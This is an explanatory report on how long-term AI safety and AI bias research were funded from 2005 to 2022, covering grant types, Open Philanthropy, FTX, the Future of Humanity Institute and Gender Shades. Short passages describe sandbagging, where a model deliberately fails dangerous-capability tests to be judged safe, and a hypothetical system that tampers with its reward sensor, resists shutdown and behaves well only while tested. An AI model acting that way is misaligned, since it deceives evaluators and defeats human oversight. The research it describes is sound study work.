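# Funding and academic posts for long-term AI safety and for research on AI bias and harm, 2005 to 2026

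## What the two fields study and how research on them is paid for

Two research communities study how artificial intelligence goes wrong. Long-term safety researchers work on how to keep very capable AI systems under human control and prevent a catastrophe. Their work is called long-term even when they expect such systems within a few years. Present-harms research, better known as AI ethics or fairness research, deals with discrimination, error, surveillance and other damage from systems already in use. Although they disagree about what the problem is, both communities warn that the world invests too little in it, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) note in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

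Little of this research earns revenue, so it depends on funding from governments, foundations and technology companies, including some that make the systems being studied. The terms of that funding therefore matter about as much as the amount.

### What each field does

Long-term safety researchers typically ask whether an AI system more capable than its overseers would still do what they intend, and how the overseers could find out. These questions came largely from philosophers writing about human extinction, but researchers now study them with methods from machine learning. Some work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended). Others work on interpretability (working out from a network's internals how it reaches an output) or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures).

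Deception by AI models is one problem that long-term safety researchers study. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a model that deliberately did badly, which the field calls "sandbagging", would be judged safe. Rui Zhang of Penn State University works on sandbagging, and Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder of long-term safety research (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), pointed to that work in a newsletter. One way to study the problem is to train a model to fail certain questions on purpose and then see whether a tester can tell it from a model that doesn't know the answers. Because the experimenter planted the deception, they already know which verdict is correct.

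Present-harms researchers start from people rather than from the model, and ask whom a system hurts, how badly, and who is responsible. They include computer scientists, lawyers, sociologists and philosophers. A standard example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three companies' products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They ran pictures of people with a range of skin tones through each product, which required no access to its code, and compared the error rates. The products misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

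The two fields use different methods. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. About 94 per cent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 per cent of the ethics papers, and 38 per cent analysed the insides of models, compared with 2 per cent. Studies of people made up 1.1 per cent of safety papers and 10.5 per cent of ethics papers. The big general conferences on machine learning and language processing, such as NeurIPS and ACL, published 97 per cent of the safety papers and about two thirds of the ethics papers. The remaining ethics papers appeared at three specialist meetings, the largest of which was the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

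Silva and Oduro are critics of the safety field and deliberately defined it narrowly, but a second language model agreed with 98 per cent of their decisions to keep or drop a paper. A more serious limit is that conference proceedings leave out company reports and preprints. Only 14 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, for example, but that figure would be a poor guide to how much attention the subject gets.

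### How money reaches a researcher

The table gives the usual practice. Individual agreements depart from it all the time.

| Route | Who chooses the topic | Who owns the results | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | The researcher, within a published call | Usually the university | Often three to five years |
| Foundation project grant | The researcher, from the funder's list | Usually the university, subject to the grant terms | Often six months to two years |
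| General support | The organisation | The organisation | A fixed term, often renewable |
| Company gift | The researcher, within a broad area the donor may name | The university | Until the money runs out |
| Research contract | Company and researcher together | The company often gets rights | The contract's term |
| Endowed chair | The donor names the field, the professor the projects | The professor or university | Indefinitely |
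| Fellowship | The fellow, sometimes with a mentor | Varies; often the fellow | Months to several years |
| Compute credits | The researcher, within the provider's terms | Usually the researcher or university | Until the credits run out or expire |

To get a government grant, a researcher writes a proposal, other scientists review it, and officials decide whether to fund it. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US agency that funds much of academic computer science. McKenzie (2026) reports in *FYI science policy briefs* that NSF used to require at least three outside reviewers for most grants but now requires two reviewers, sometimes with only one from outside. NSF typically lets grant recipients keep the main legal rights to what they produce, according to its *Intellectual Property* page. For awards made since 22 January 2026, researchers must deposit their papers in a public archive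 as soon as they are published, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*.

A federal grant may not run its full term. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would give the administration more power to cancel grants that conflict with the president's priorities (Knott, 2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). Congress has blocked further action on the rule until 11 December 2026, and NSF has dropped its own version for now (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*).

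Foundations move faster and have more control over what gets studied. Many publish a request for proposals, which lists topics and invites applications. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research in 2025 listed 21 topics, including tests of whether a model can hide dangerous behaviour, and marked which ones the staff liked best and which had to meet a higher standard. Applicants first submitted 300 words. The staff, with technical advisers, chose the topics and decided which applications to fund, and grants ran from $50,000 to $5 million. A separate Coefficient Giving call, on AI governance, excludes work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks, which would rule out research on biased benefit systems.

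General support is the least restricted kind of grant, since the organisation decides how to spend it. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy offered general support to research organisations outside universities, while academics could apply for money for a single project or to set up a new laboratory.

Company money comes as a gift or under a contract. *Contract Accord 11* (2019), a guide from UIDP, a partnership of universities and companies, sets out the difference. A company making a gift may name a field or even a particular laboratory, but it may not require a defined statement of work, take rights to the results, see papers before publication or reclaim unspent money. If it wants such terms, the parties need a research contract. Under a contract, according to Wayne State University, the sponsor may even determine the test protocol. The University of Utah's *Funding Determination*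 guide lists audit rights among the usual contract terms.

UIDP observes that gifts are usually a small fraction of what a company gives a university, because companies like to get something in return. When a company sponsors research on its own products, the key term in the agreement is its right to see a draft. A gift carries no such right, but the company is not obliged to give again the next year.

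Companies and foundations also run sponsored programmes that offer money, computing or data on stated terms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for larger ones, over one or two years.

To endow a chair, a donor gives a university capital to invest, and part of the return pays for a professorship. At a payout of 4 per cent, $5 million provides $200,000 a year for as long as the fund keeps its value. The donor has influence only once, when naming the field. Fellowships support a person more than a project. Under the federal regulation *Awards not primarily for research*, NSF claims no rights to its fellows' inventions.

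Compute credits are prepaid use of a cloud provider's machines or a company's AI model. They matter because experiments on large models are expensive. A company that values donated credits at list price reports a larger donation than the credits cost it to provide.

### Overheads and soft money

Part of most university grants goes on overheads, also called indirect costs, which are buildings, administration and other running expenses that a university cannot assign to one project. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits overheads for universities to 10 per cent of direct costs, so a grant with $100 of direct costs may include up to $10 of overheads, for a total of $110. For other organisations the limit is typically 15 per cent, according to Coefficient Giving's answers to applicants.

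Other funders pay higher overhead rates. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, pays a flat 29 per cent, according to Funding for Real Change's *Synthesis report*. US universities negotiate their rates for federal grants with the government, and at large research universities these often exceed 50 per cent. Out of $1.1 million, a laboratory gets $1 million at a 10 per cent rate, about $853,000 at 29 per cent and about $710,000 at 55 per cent. The gap for federal grants is somewhat smaller in practice, because the negotiated rate does not apply to every cost. When a funder pays a low rate, the university has to cover the rest of its overheads, such as heating, from other money.

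Some universities waive overheads on gifts, and Open Philanthropy offered to route grants through their gift offices to stay within its limit on overheads. UIDP tells companies not to use gifts to avoid overheads they would otherwise owe.

Soft money is pay that depends on grants and ends when they do. Universities guarantee the salaries of tenured professors, but usually not those of postdoctoral researchers. Open Philanthropy's project grants in the 2025 call typically covered salaries for six months to two years, which is shorter than most doctorates. A group that depends on such grants has to start looking for the next one before the first project has produced much. This explains the interest in start-up packages for new professors, in which the foundation equips the laboratory and the university pays the salary.

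### Subjects that both fields claim

Funding for each field is hard to total because many projects do not belong clearly to one or the other. A method for tracing how a network makes decisions might uncover a concealed goal or show that a lending model relies on the applicant's postcode. Work on robustness, meaning reliable behaviour under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, helps self-driving cars recognise defaced road signs and chatbots refuse to give bomb-making instructions. A model that leaks its training data breaches the privacy of the people in the data and is also a security problem for its developer.

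US government agencies use one heading, "trustworthy AI", for safety, robustness, interpretability, privacy and fairness. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that bias, misinformation and privacy harms are part of AI safety because the field aims to prevent every kind of harm from AI. Silva and Oduro instead reserved "safety" for highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control, because AI companies' own safety policies use the word that way. Under their rules for borderline cases, for example, techniques for training on private data without exposing it count as ethics, while attacks that extract data from a large language model count as safety.

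Changing the definitions can shrink a count of safety research by nearly three quarters, but it affects a count of present-harms research much less. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from overlapping conferences for a study of co-authorship and had defined safety more broadly. Of the 2,091 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled ethics, Silva and Oduro also labelled 81 per cent ethics. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller labelled safety, Silva and Oduro labelled only 27 per cent safety. They put most of the others in a class for the reliability of ordinary models or in general machine learning.

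### One grant under three definitions

Suppose a foundation gives a computer scientist $500,000 to explain why a model that ranks job applicants prefers some CVs to others.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, would classify this work as safety research, so all $500,000 would count as safety funding. ETO's definition covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects, and its list of included topics has both explainability and undesired bias.

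*Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of NSF's spending on trustworthy AI, gives a project almost identical to this one as its example of interpretability, which it treats as a separate category from "robustness/safety" and fairness. Classified by primary purpose, the grant therefore adds $500,000 to the total for trustworthy AI and nothing to the totals for safety or fairness.

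Under Silva and Oduro's rules it depends on who gets the explanation. If the project produces explanations for rejected applicants, it is ethics, and the present-harms column gains $500,000. If it produces a diagnostic tool for the engineers who run the model, it belongs with reliability, and neither field gains a penny. (Roytburg and Miller's keyword score would split the difference. "Explainability" is on their safety list and "AI in employment" on their ethics list, so a paper matching one of each scores 0.5 and counts as mixed.)

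The scientist would have had trouble getting the money from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which required projects to study large language models or to yield insights that might transfer to them. Many hiring models are not large language models. But if the employer used one to screen applicants, the same project might have qualified, and a budget meant for keeping powerful AI under control would have paid for research on unfair hiring.

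## Long-term safety, 2005 to 2022: a few institutes and one large donor

Long-term AI safety had little funding before 2015. In 2014 two organisations did almost all the research on controlling very capable AI, and together they spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In 2022 Open Philanthropy alone gave the field about $73 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

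### The first institutes

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study what might end or transform human civilisation. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, paid for it from his gift of more than £70 million to the university, then the largest in Oxford's history. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI's small share was enough to fund a few people for three years.

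The Future of Humanity Institute was short of money for a decade. Sandberg (2024) reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that, up to 2014, the Oxford Martin School contributed £2.5 million, the reinsurance company Amlin £0.9 million, and private donors most of the rest. Excluding project grants from research agencies, the institute's funding came to roughly £400,000 a year.

Little of this early money was for AI. A European Union grant paid for work on the ethics of human enhancement. Amlin funded work on whether insurers that rely on the same few catastrophe models might all fail together. Sandberg, who joined in 2006, recalls that the staff sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI became a major subject only around 2011, after the AI chapter of Bostrom's planned book on extinction risks had outgrown the rest. He published it as *Superintelligence* in 2014,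 and it became a bestseller that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised.

FHI's only real counterpart in 2014 was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was not part of a university. Its researchers did mathematics and built toy models. One problem they worked on was how to design a machine with no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting its goals. AI Impacts reports that by the end of 2016 MIRI had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, which made it the largest technical group in the field.

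Individual donors paid for much of MIRI's work, and some of them had made their money in cryptocurrency. The *Timeline of AI safety* records several such gifts in 2017, when prices were high. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency Ether, gave $4 million and an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million, almost nine times MIRI's budget for 2016. Such gifts come with few conditions, but they depend on cryptocurrency prices and are too unpredictable to plan a research programme around.

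Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at FHI, helped set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 and became its first executive director. In 2015 CSER shared a £1 million grant with FHI, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports all kinds of academic research.

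### How FHI closed

After *Superintelligence* came out, FHI was no longer short of money. Its researchers won $1.8 million in the 2015 grant round described below, and the European Research Council gave it €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times what FHI had received from Martin's school, Amlin and private donors in its first eleven years. At its peak the institute had around 40 staff.

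FHI never managed to spend a large part of that grant. In 2020 its parent, the Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring or raising funds, which former staff saw as an attempt to stifle them. They had long complained about paperwork. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. When a donor offered to pay for an expansion of FHI's COVID-19 forecasting, staff found it too difficult to get the money through the university.

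Others put much of the blame on FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built its training programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and told Bostrom in a letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group, outlived FHI in the same faculty, which suggests that a group could survive under the rules.

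The new money probably made the quarrel worse. Philosophers judge one another by papers in prestigious journals, and researchers have less reason to write them when their donor doesn't ask for them. Ough found that the mismatch grew as FHI attracted funding with fewer obligations. FHI once asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and the university reacted badly.

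In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, with an apology, because a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Late that year the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining staff contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Bostrom says the university cited a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute and denied any connection with the email. In its public statement, Oxford mentioned only a regular review of its research structures. FHI's own notice blamed "administrative headwinds" from the faculty. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports that Sandberg concedes in the final report that FHI may have needed to invest more in university politics. FHI's largest team had already left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for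 the Governance of AI.

### The 2015 grant round

Until 2015, an ordinary computer science professor who wanted to study how to control advanced AI had no obvious funder to apply to. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), then a volunteer-run charity in Boston, changed this after holding a conference in Puerto Rico that January. Many leading AI researchers signed its open letter calling for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk responded by donating $10 million. CSER (2015), which Musk advised, reported that most of the gift would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

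FLI invited public applications for about $6 million of the money. Open Philanthropy described these as the first set of grants explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. The Future of Life Institute (2015) announced that March that about 300 teams had applied, asking for about $100 million in total, and that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. A panel made the final choice in late June.

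The panel chose 37 projects, about one for every eight applicants. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the total funding at about $7 million, while the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists it as $6.5 million.

Musk's gift required FLI to spend $2 million a year for three years, so every one-year project it funded would leave money unused in the later years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which solved this problem and let the panel fund all the projects it rated most highly. Without that money, about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded, although FLI might have kept some of them by cutting other budgets.

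Open Philanthropy also had some influence over the selection. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that 11 proposals deserved a second look. Ten of them reached the second round and four won grants.

The academics' proposals were often closer to everyday computer science than to *Superintelligence*. Three projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, proposed to teach machines what people want by having them observe human behaviour. Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, wanted systems that detect situations their designers never thought of and become cautious. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions. Another team worked on software that writes programs from a user's examples. They complained that such software takes people too literally and, when asked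 for a word that starts with the letter A, might return just "a".

Other grants went to a study of autonomous weapons, a study of AI's economic effects, and MIRI's mathematical work. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) put the largest grant at $1.5 million, about the same as the £1 million that Oxford and Cambridge shared. AI Impacts received much less, $49,310 from FLI. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

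Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the projects after eighteen months. It cites FLI's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy's staff had also become more worried that some researchers had relabelled work they would have done anyway. The number of papers cannot settle that, since relabelled work gets published too. Of the eight projects that were probably funded only because of Open Philanthropy's contribution, staff judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy was assessing its own grant, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication, but the assessment is too mixed to look like advertising.

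Small budgets were a problem for many of the projects, which ran for three years on about $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost more than that. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and it capped overheads at 15 per cent. Some strong teams at leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because of these limits. Open Philanthropy thought this might also be why the winners included relatively little deep learning, the technique behind today's large models.

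The round may have mattered more for the people it reached than for the work it funded. Partly because of FLI's open letter, an NSF official contacted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who persuaded the agency to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation compared causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (whether more work would help). In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, applied these tests to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and announced that the subject would be a major priority.

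Karnofsky based his argument for importance on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. He put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, meaning AI that brought about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected most of the effects to be good, but thought that someone might misuse such a system or its makers might lose control of it, and that the damage could be global. He considered a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, but thought the potential harm was great enough to outweigh the low probability.

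Karnofsky held the 10 per cent figure with only "moderate robustness" and was highly confident only of 1 per cent. Using the lower figure would cut the expected value by a factor of ten. He also called much of the reasoning highly debatable. Events so far have supported him more than the doubters. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive admits that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' AI work, and that people who expected rapid progress have predicted better than he did.

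Karnofsky also considered the problem neglected. The few small organisations working on it had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Musk was the only other large private funder he knew of, and Musk was by then occupied with OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Karnofsky acknowledged that he could be wrong, because several rich AI companies had shown an interest in safety and might end up doing all the useful work themselves.

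His biggest doubt had been whether safety research was tractable. If transformative AI was decades away, engineers might build it with methods nobody had yet invented, and safety work on current methods would be wasted. He changed his mind partly because a 20-year horizon made current methods more likely to matter, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could start on immediately.

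One of these concerned systems that learn by maximising a reward signal. A program that plays a video game can only raise its reward by raising the score. A more capable system with access to the real world might tamper with the sensor that measures its reward and then prevent anyone from switching it off. It might behave well in every test, because it could do this only once it was capable enough. Karnofsky also argued that even if this research led nowhere, it would train people the world might later need.

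The three tests put research on present harms at a disadvantage. Karnofsky considered job losses and inequality but ranked them lower because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and already have more people working on them. A biased hiring model would have scored poorly by the same reasoning. This would have been true whatever the staff felt about discrimination, because a test that gives more weight to extreme outcomes will nearly always rank a small chance of global catastrophe above a certain but limited injustice.

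### The large grants and the yearly totals

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* called this the funder's biggest grant to the field up to then. Open Philanthropy chose Russell because its staff knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks that concerned them. His other funding came to about $2.1 million, mostly from the Leverhulme Trust and spread over ten years.

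Open Philanthropy then made two much larger grants. It gave OpenAI $30 million in general support in March 2017, and in 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. It later gave $15.7 million to university researchers, including David Bau at Northeastern and Roger Grosse at Toronto, through an open call for alignment research on deep-learning systems. The university grants partly filled the gap left by the 2015 round.

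The available totals do not all measure the same thing.

| Year | Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by the whole field |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending by the whole field |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending by the whole field |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Spending by the whole field (forecast) |
| 2017 | about $43 million | Open Philanthropy's new grants |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Spending by effective altruists |
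| 2021 | about $82 million | Open Philanthropy's new grants |
| 2022 | about $73 million | Open Philanthropy's new grants |

(Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Many of the field's donors and researchers belong to it.)

The figures for whole-field spending come from AI Impacts, which tried to count money when researchers spent it. For the 2015 round, for example, it assumed that grantees spent nothing that year, 37 per cent of their money in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. Totals of new grants include the whole sum in the year of the award. This is why one source can put the field's 2017 spending at about $10 million while another shows a single foundation giving $43 million that year. The OpenAI grant accounts for $30 million of the $43 million, and without it 2017 looks like a year of steady growth.

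The grant to CSET creates the same problem for 2019. It was larger than the $40 million that the career advice group 80,000 Hours estimated effective altruists had spent on AI safety worldwide that year, so 80,000 Hours must have either spread the grant over several years or left it out. Counting all of a five-year, $11 million grant to CHAI in 2021 likewise overstates funding for that year and understates it for the next four. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.7 million and its median was $265,000, which is consistent with a few very large grants making up much of the total.

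Salaries also distort the comparison. AI Impacts assumed that a safety researcher at a company cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. When a poorly paid researcher left a non-profit for OpenAI, the recorded cost of their work could rise about tenfold, even though the number of researchers in the field had not changed.

### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. By August it had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, gave the field less than a quarter as much in the whole year.

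The Future Fund accepted only about 4 per cent of applications, but some of its grants were large. It gave $5 million to Ought, a non-profit, to build an AI research assistant called Elicit, $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for alignment theory. It also gave $490,000 for a student programme and $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference. Ough writes that every other person at FHI's offices in Oxford seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy.

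FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the giving stopped. Grantees who were still waiting for promised money were left short, and the bankruptcy process required many recipients of gifts made after 11 August to return them. For an organisation that relies on temporary grants, losing a grant this way is worse than being rejected, because it may already have hired people in reliance on the money.

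Nobody has a firm figure for how much the grantees kept. The $32 million estimate leaves out gifts made after 1 August, but it may include awards that FTX never paid.

### Dependence on one donor

In 2022, researchers whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other sources of funding. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly two thirds of what the field's four main funds gave to long-term safety, and without the FTX Future Fund its share would have been almost 90 per cent. These shares exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Even the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, got about 40 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy that year.

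Researchers who depend on one large donor may come to share its views. Karnofsky raised this concern himself in 2016, when he wrote that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber" that reinforced his view of AI. The circle was small. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, had previously worked at FHI and FLI and been a research associate at MIRI, three of the organisations he might be asked to assess. In the 2015 round, eight of the 37 grants went to effective altruists who would probably have done similar work anyway.

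Karnofsky looked for people who disagreed with him. Before committing himself, he asked to speak with 35 AI researchers who had no strong ties to Open Philanthropy, and 25 had agreed by the time he wrote. Most of those he spoke to had given the subject little thought, and he met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But a few prominent researchers he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample leaned towards people willing to take the subject seriously.

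The usual defence is that nobody else would have paid, and the record mostly supports this. Coefficient Giving recalls that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks when it started, and that its early grants felt highly speculative. Other funders included Martin, the Leverhulme Trust, the European Research Council and the US defence research agency DARPA, which gave Russell about $280,000. None of them offered close to $30 million in general support.

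Universities' contributions from ordinary academic funding are harder to estimate. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a figure of about $1 million a year before 2023, with a range from $220,000 to $64 million depending on how much related research one counts. At the top of that range, universities' contributions would have been comparable to Open Philanthropy's.

Still, the defence explains why the field had one main donor without showing that the donor's choices were broad. A second donor would have helped most if it had different tastes, but the FTX Future Fund added little variety even while it lasted, because its money came from the same movement. FLI's 2015 grant round added more. When Open Philanthropy's staff looked back at the six policy and strategy projects FLI had funded, they thought, with low confidence, that they were unlikely to have wanted to fund them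 directly.

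## Bias and harm, 2014 to 2022: foundations, public grants and company money

Research on present harms never had a dominant donor like Open Philanthropy. Two of its main funds in this period, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and a US government programme on fairness, were each smaller than the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in a single grant. Foundations and technology companies paid for much of the rest. Researchers criticised some of those companies' products, and people in the field have argued ever since about how company money affects the research.

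### Workshops and first institutes

In December 2014 the researchers Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at the NeurIPS conference. The workshop, known as FAT ML, ran each year as a side event at larger meetings. In 2018 it became a separate conference, now called FAccT.

According to *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022), the conference's organisers credit the change to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which gave them $166,714. They had thought the field would need an annotated bibliography, but within a year there were too many papers for anyone to keep one up to date. Barocas says that people from different disciplines met at the conference and came back the next year with a joint paper. The conference also gave young academics somewhere to publish, and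 in computer science a paper at a good conference counts towards a job much as a journal article does in other fields.

Two research institutes with close ties to technology companies opened in New York. danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft, founded Data & Society in 2014 with initial money from Microsoft. AI Now grew out of a 2016 symposium led by Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google, and became an institute at New York University in 2017. That year's symposium sold all 299 public places and had a waiting list of 390. Google hosted parties at its offices to watch the livestream.

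The Initiative gave AI Now $662,000 and Data & Society $200,000. AI Now used its grant partly to develop "algorithmic impact assessments", in which a public agency examines the likely effects of an automated system. It reported that the Canadian government had proposed requiring them. Data & Society planned to study the human labour that AI systems depend on and often hide, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. Data & Society now leads a $3 million project for the funding programme Humanity AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

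### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, brought the subject to public attention. The paper, presented at the first stand-alone conference, began with the photographs that developers use to test face-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one US government test set and 86.2 per cent of another widely available set. Only 4.4 per cent of the people in the government set were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail on all of them and still score above 95 per cent on that set.

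Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments have many women and whose populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of faces each product got wrong.

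| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the first row would think all three products worked fairly well. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the set but accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the errors. Skin colour alone does not explain the pattern, since Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men.

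Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments could explain the pattern of errors. They looked at the 437 South African portraits separately, because these were consistent in quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product made mistakes only on darker-skinned women.

The audit tested whether software could guess a person's gender, which is a different task from identifying a suspect for the police. But the official portraits it used were easy to classify because the light was steady and people faced the camera, so the researchers expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

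Gebru was working for Microsoft's research arm when "Gender Shades" reported that a Microsoft product misclassified the gender of one in five darker-skinned women. In this case, working for a company evidently did not prevent a researcher from criticizing it.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

Four donors supplied the Initiative's $26 million. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million, as did Luminate, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $1 million. At the launch in January 2017, MIT Media Lab put the total at $27 million and also listed the investor Jim Pallotta. The Initiative's backers saw it as a counterweight to the technology industry, though more than three quarters of the money came from two technology fortunes.

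The Initiative made its choices quickly and informally, in what Etulain and colleagues describe as a "Silicon Valley mindset". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, which ran it together, received $14.5 million of the $23.3 million it awarded. Another $8.1 million went out in 29 grants to organisations that the director and the two centres found through their own networks, so personal connections helped in this field as well as in long-term safety. Only $750,000, about 3 per cent, went through an open call for projects on AI and the news. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had invited public applications for about $6 million in 2015.

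Some of the Initiative's money went to groups that also appear in the history of long-term safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI, received $250,000 for work that included surveys of what AI experts expected. The Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge received about $252,000 to bring lawyers and engineers together to work on interpretability, because a new European privacy law had raised the question of when people are owed an explanation.

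Etulain and colleagues evaluated the Initiative as its funding ended. Ten of the 39 grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or company practice. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used its $500,000 grant to hire a policy lawyer and contributed to eight local bans on government face surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, helped defendants win access to the code of DNA-analysis software that had implicated them in crimes. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a bias test that Amazon built into one of its cloud products, publicly crediting their paper.

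Grantees produced more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Seven grantees, which had received about $1.4 million in total, reported no results beyond their papers or prototypes.

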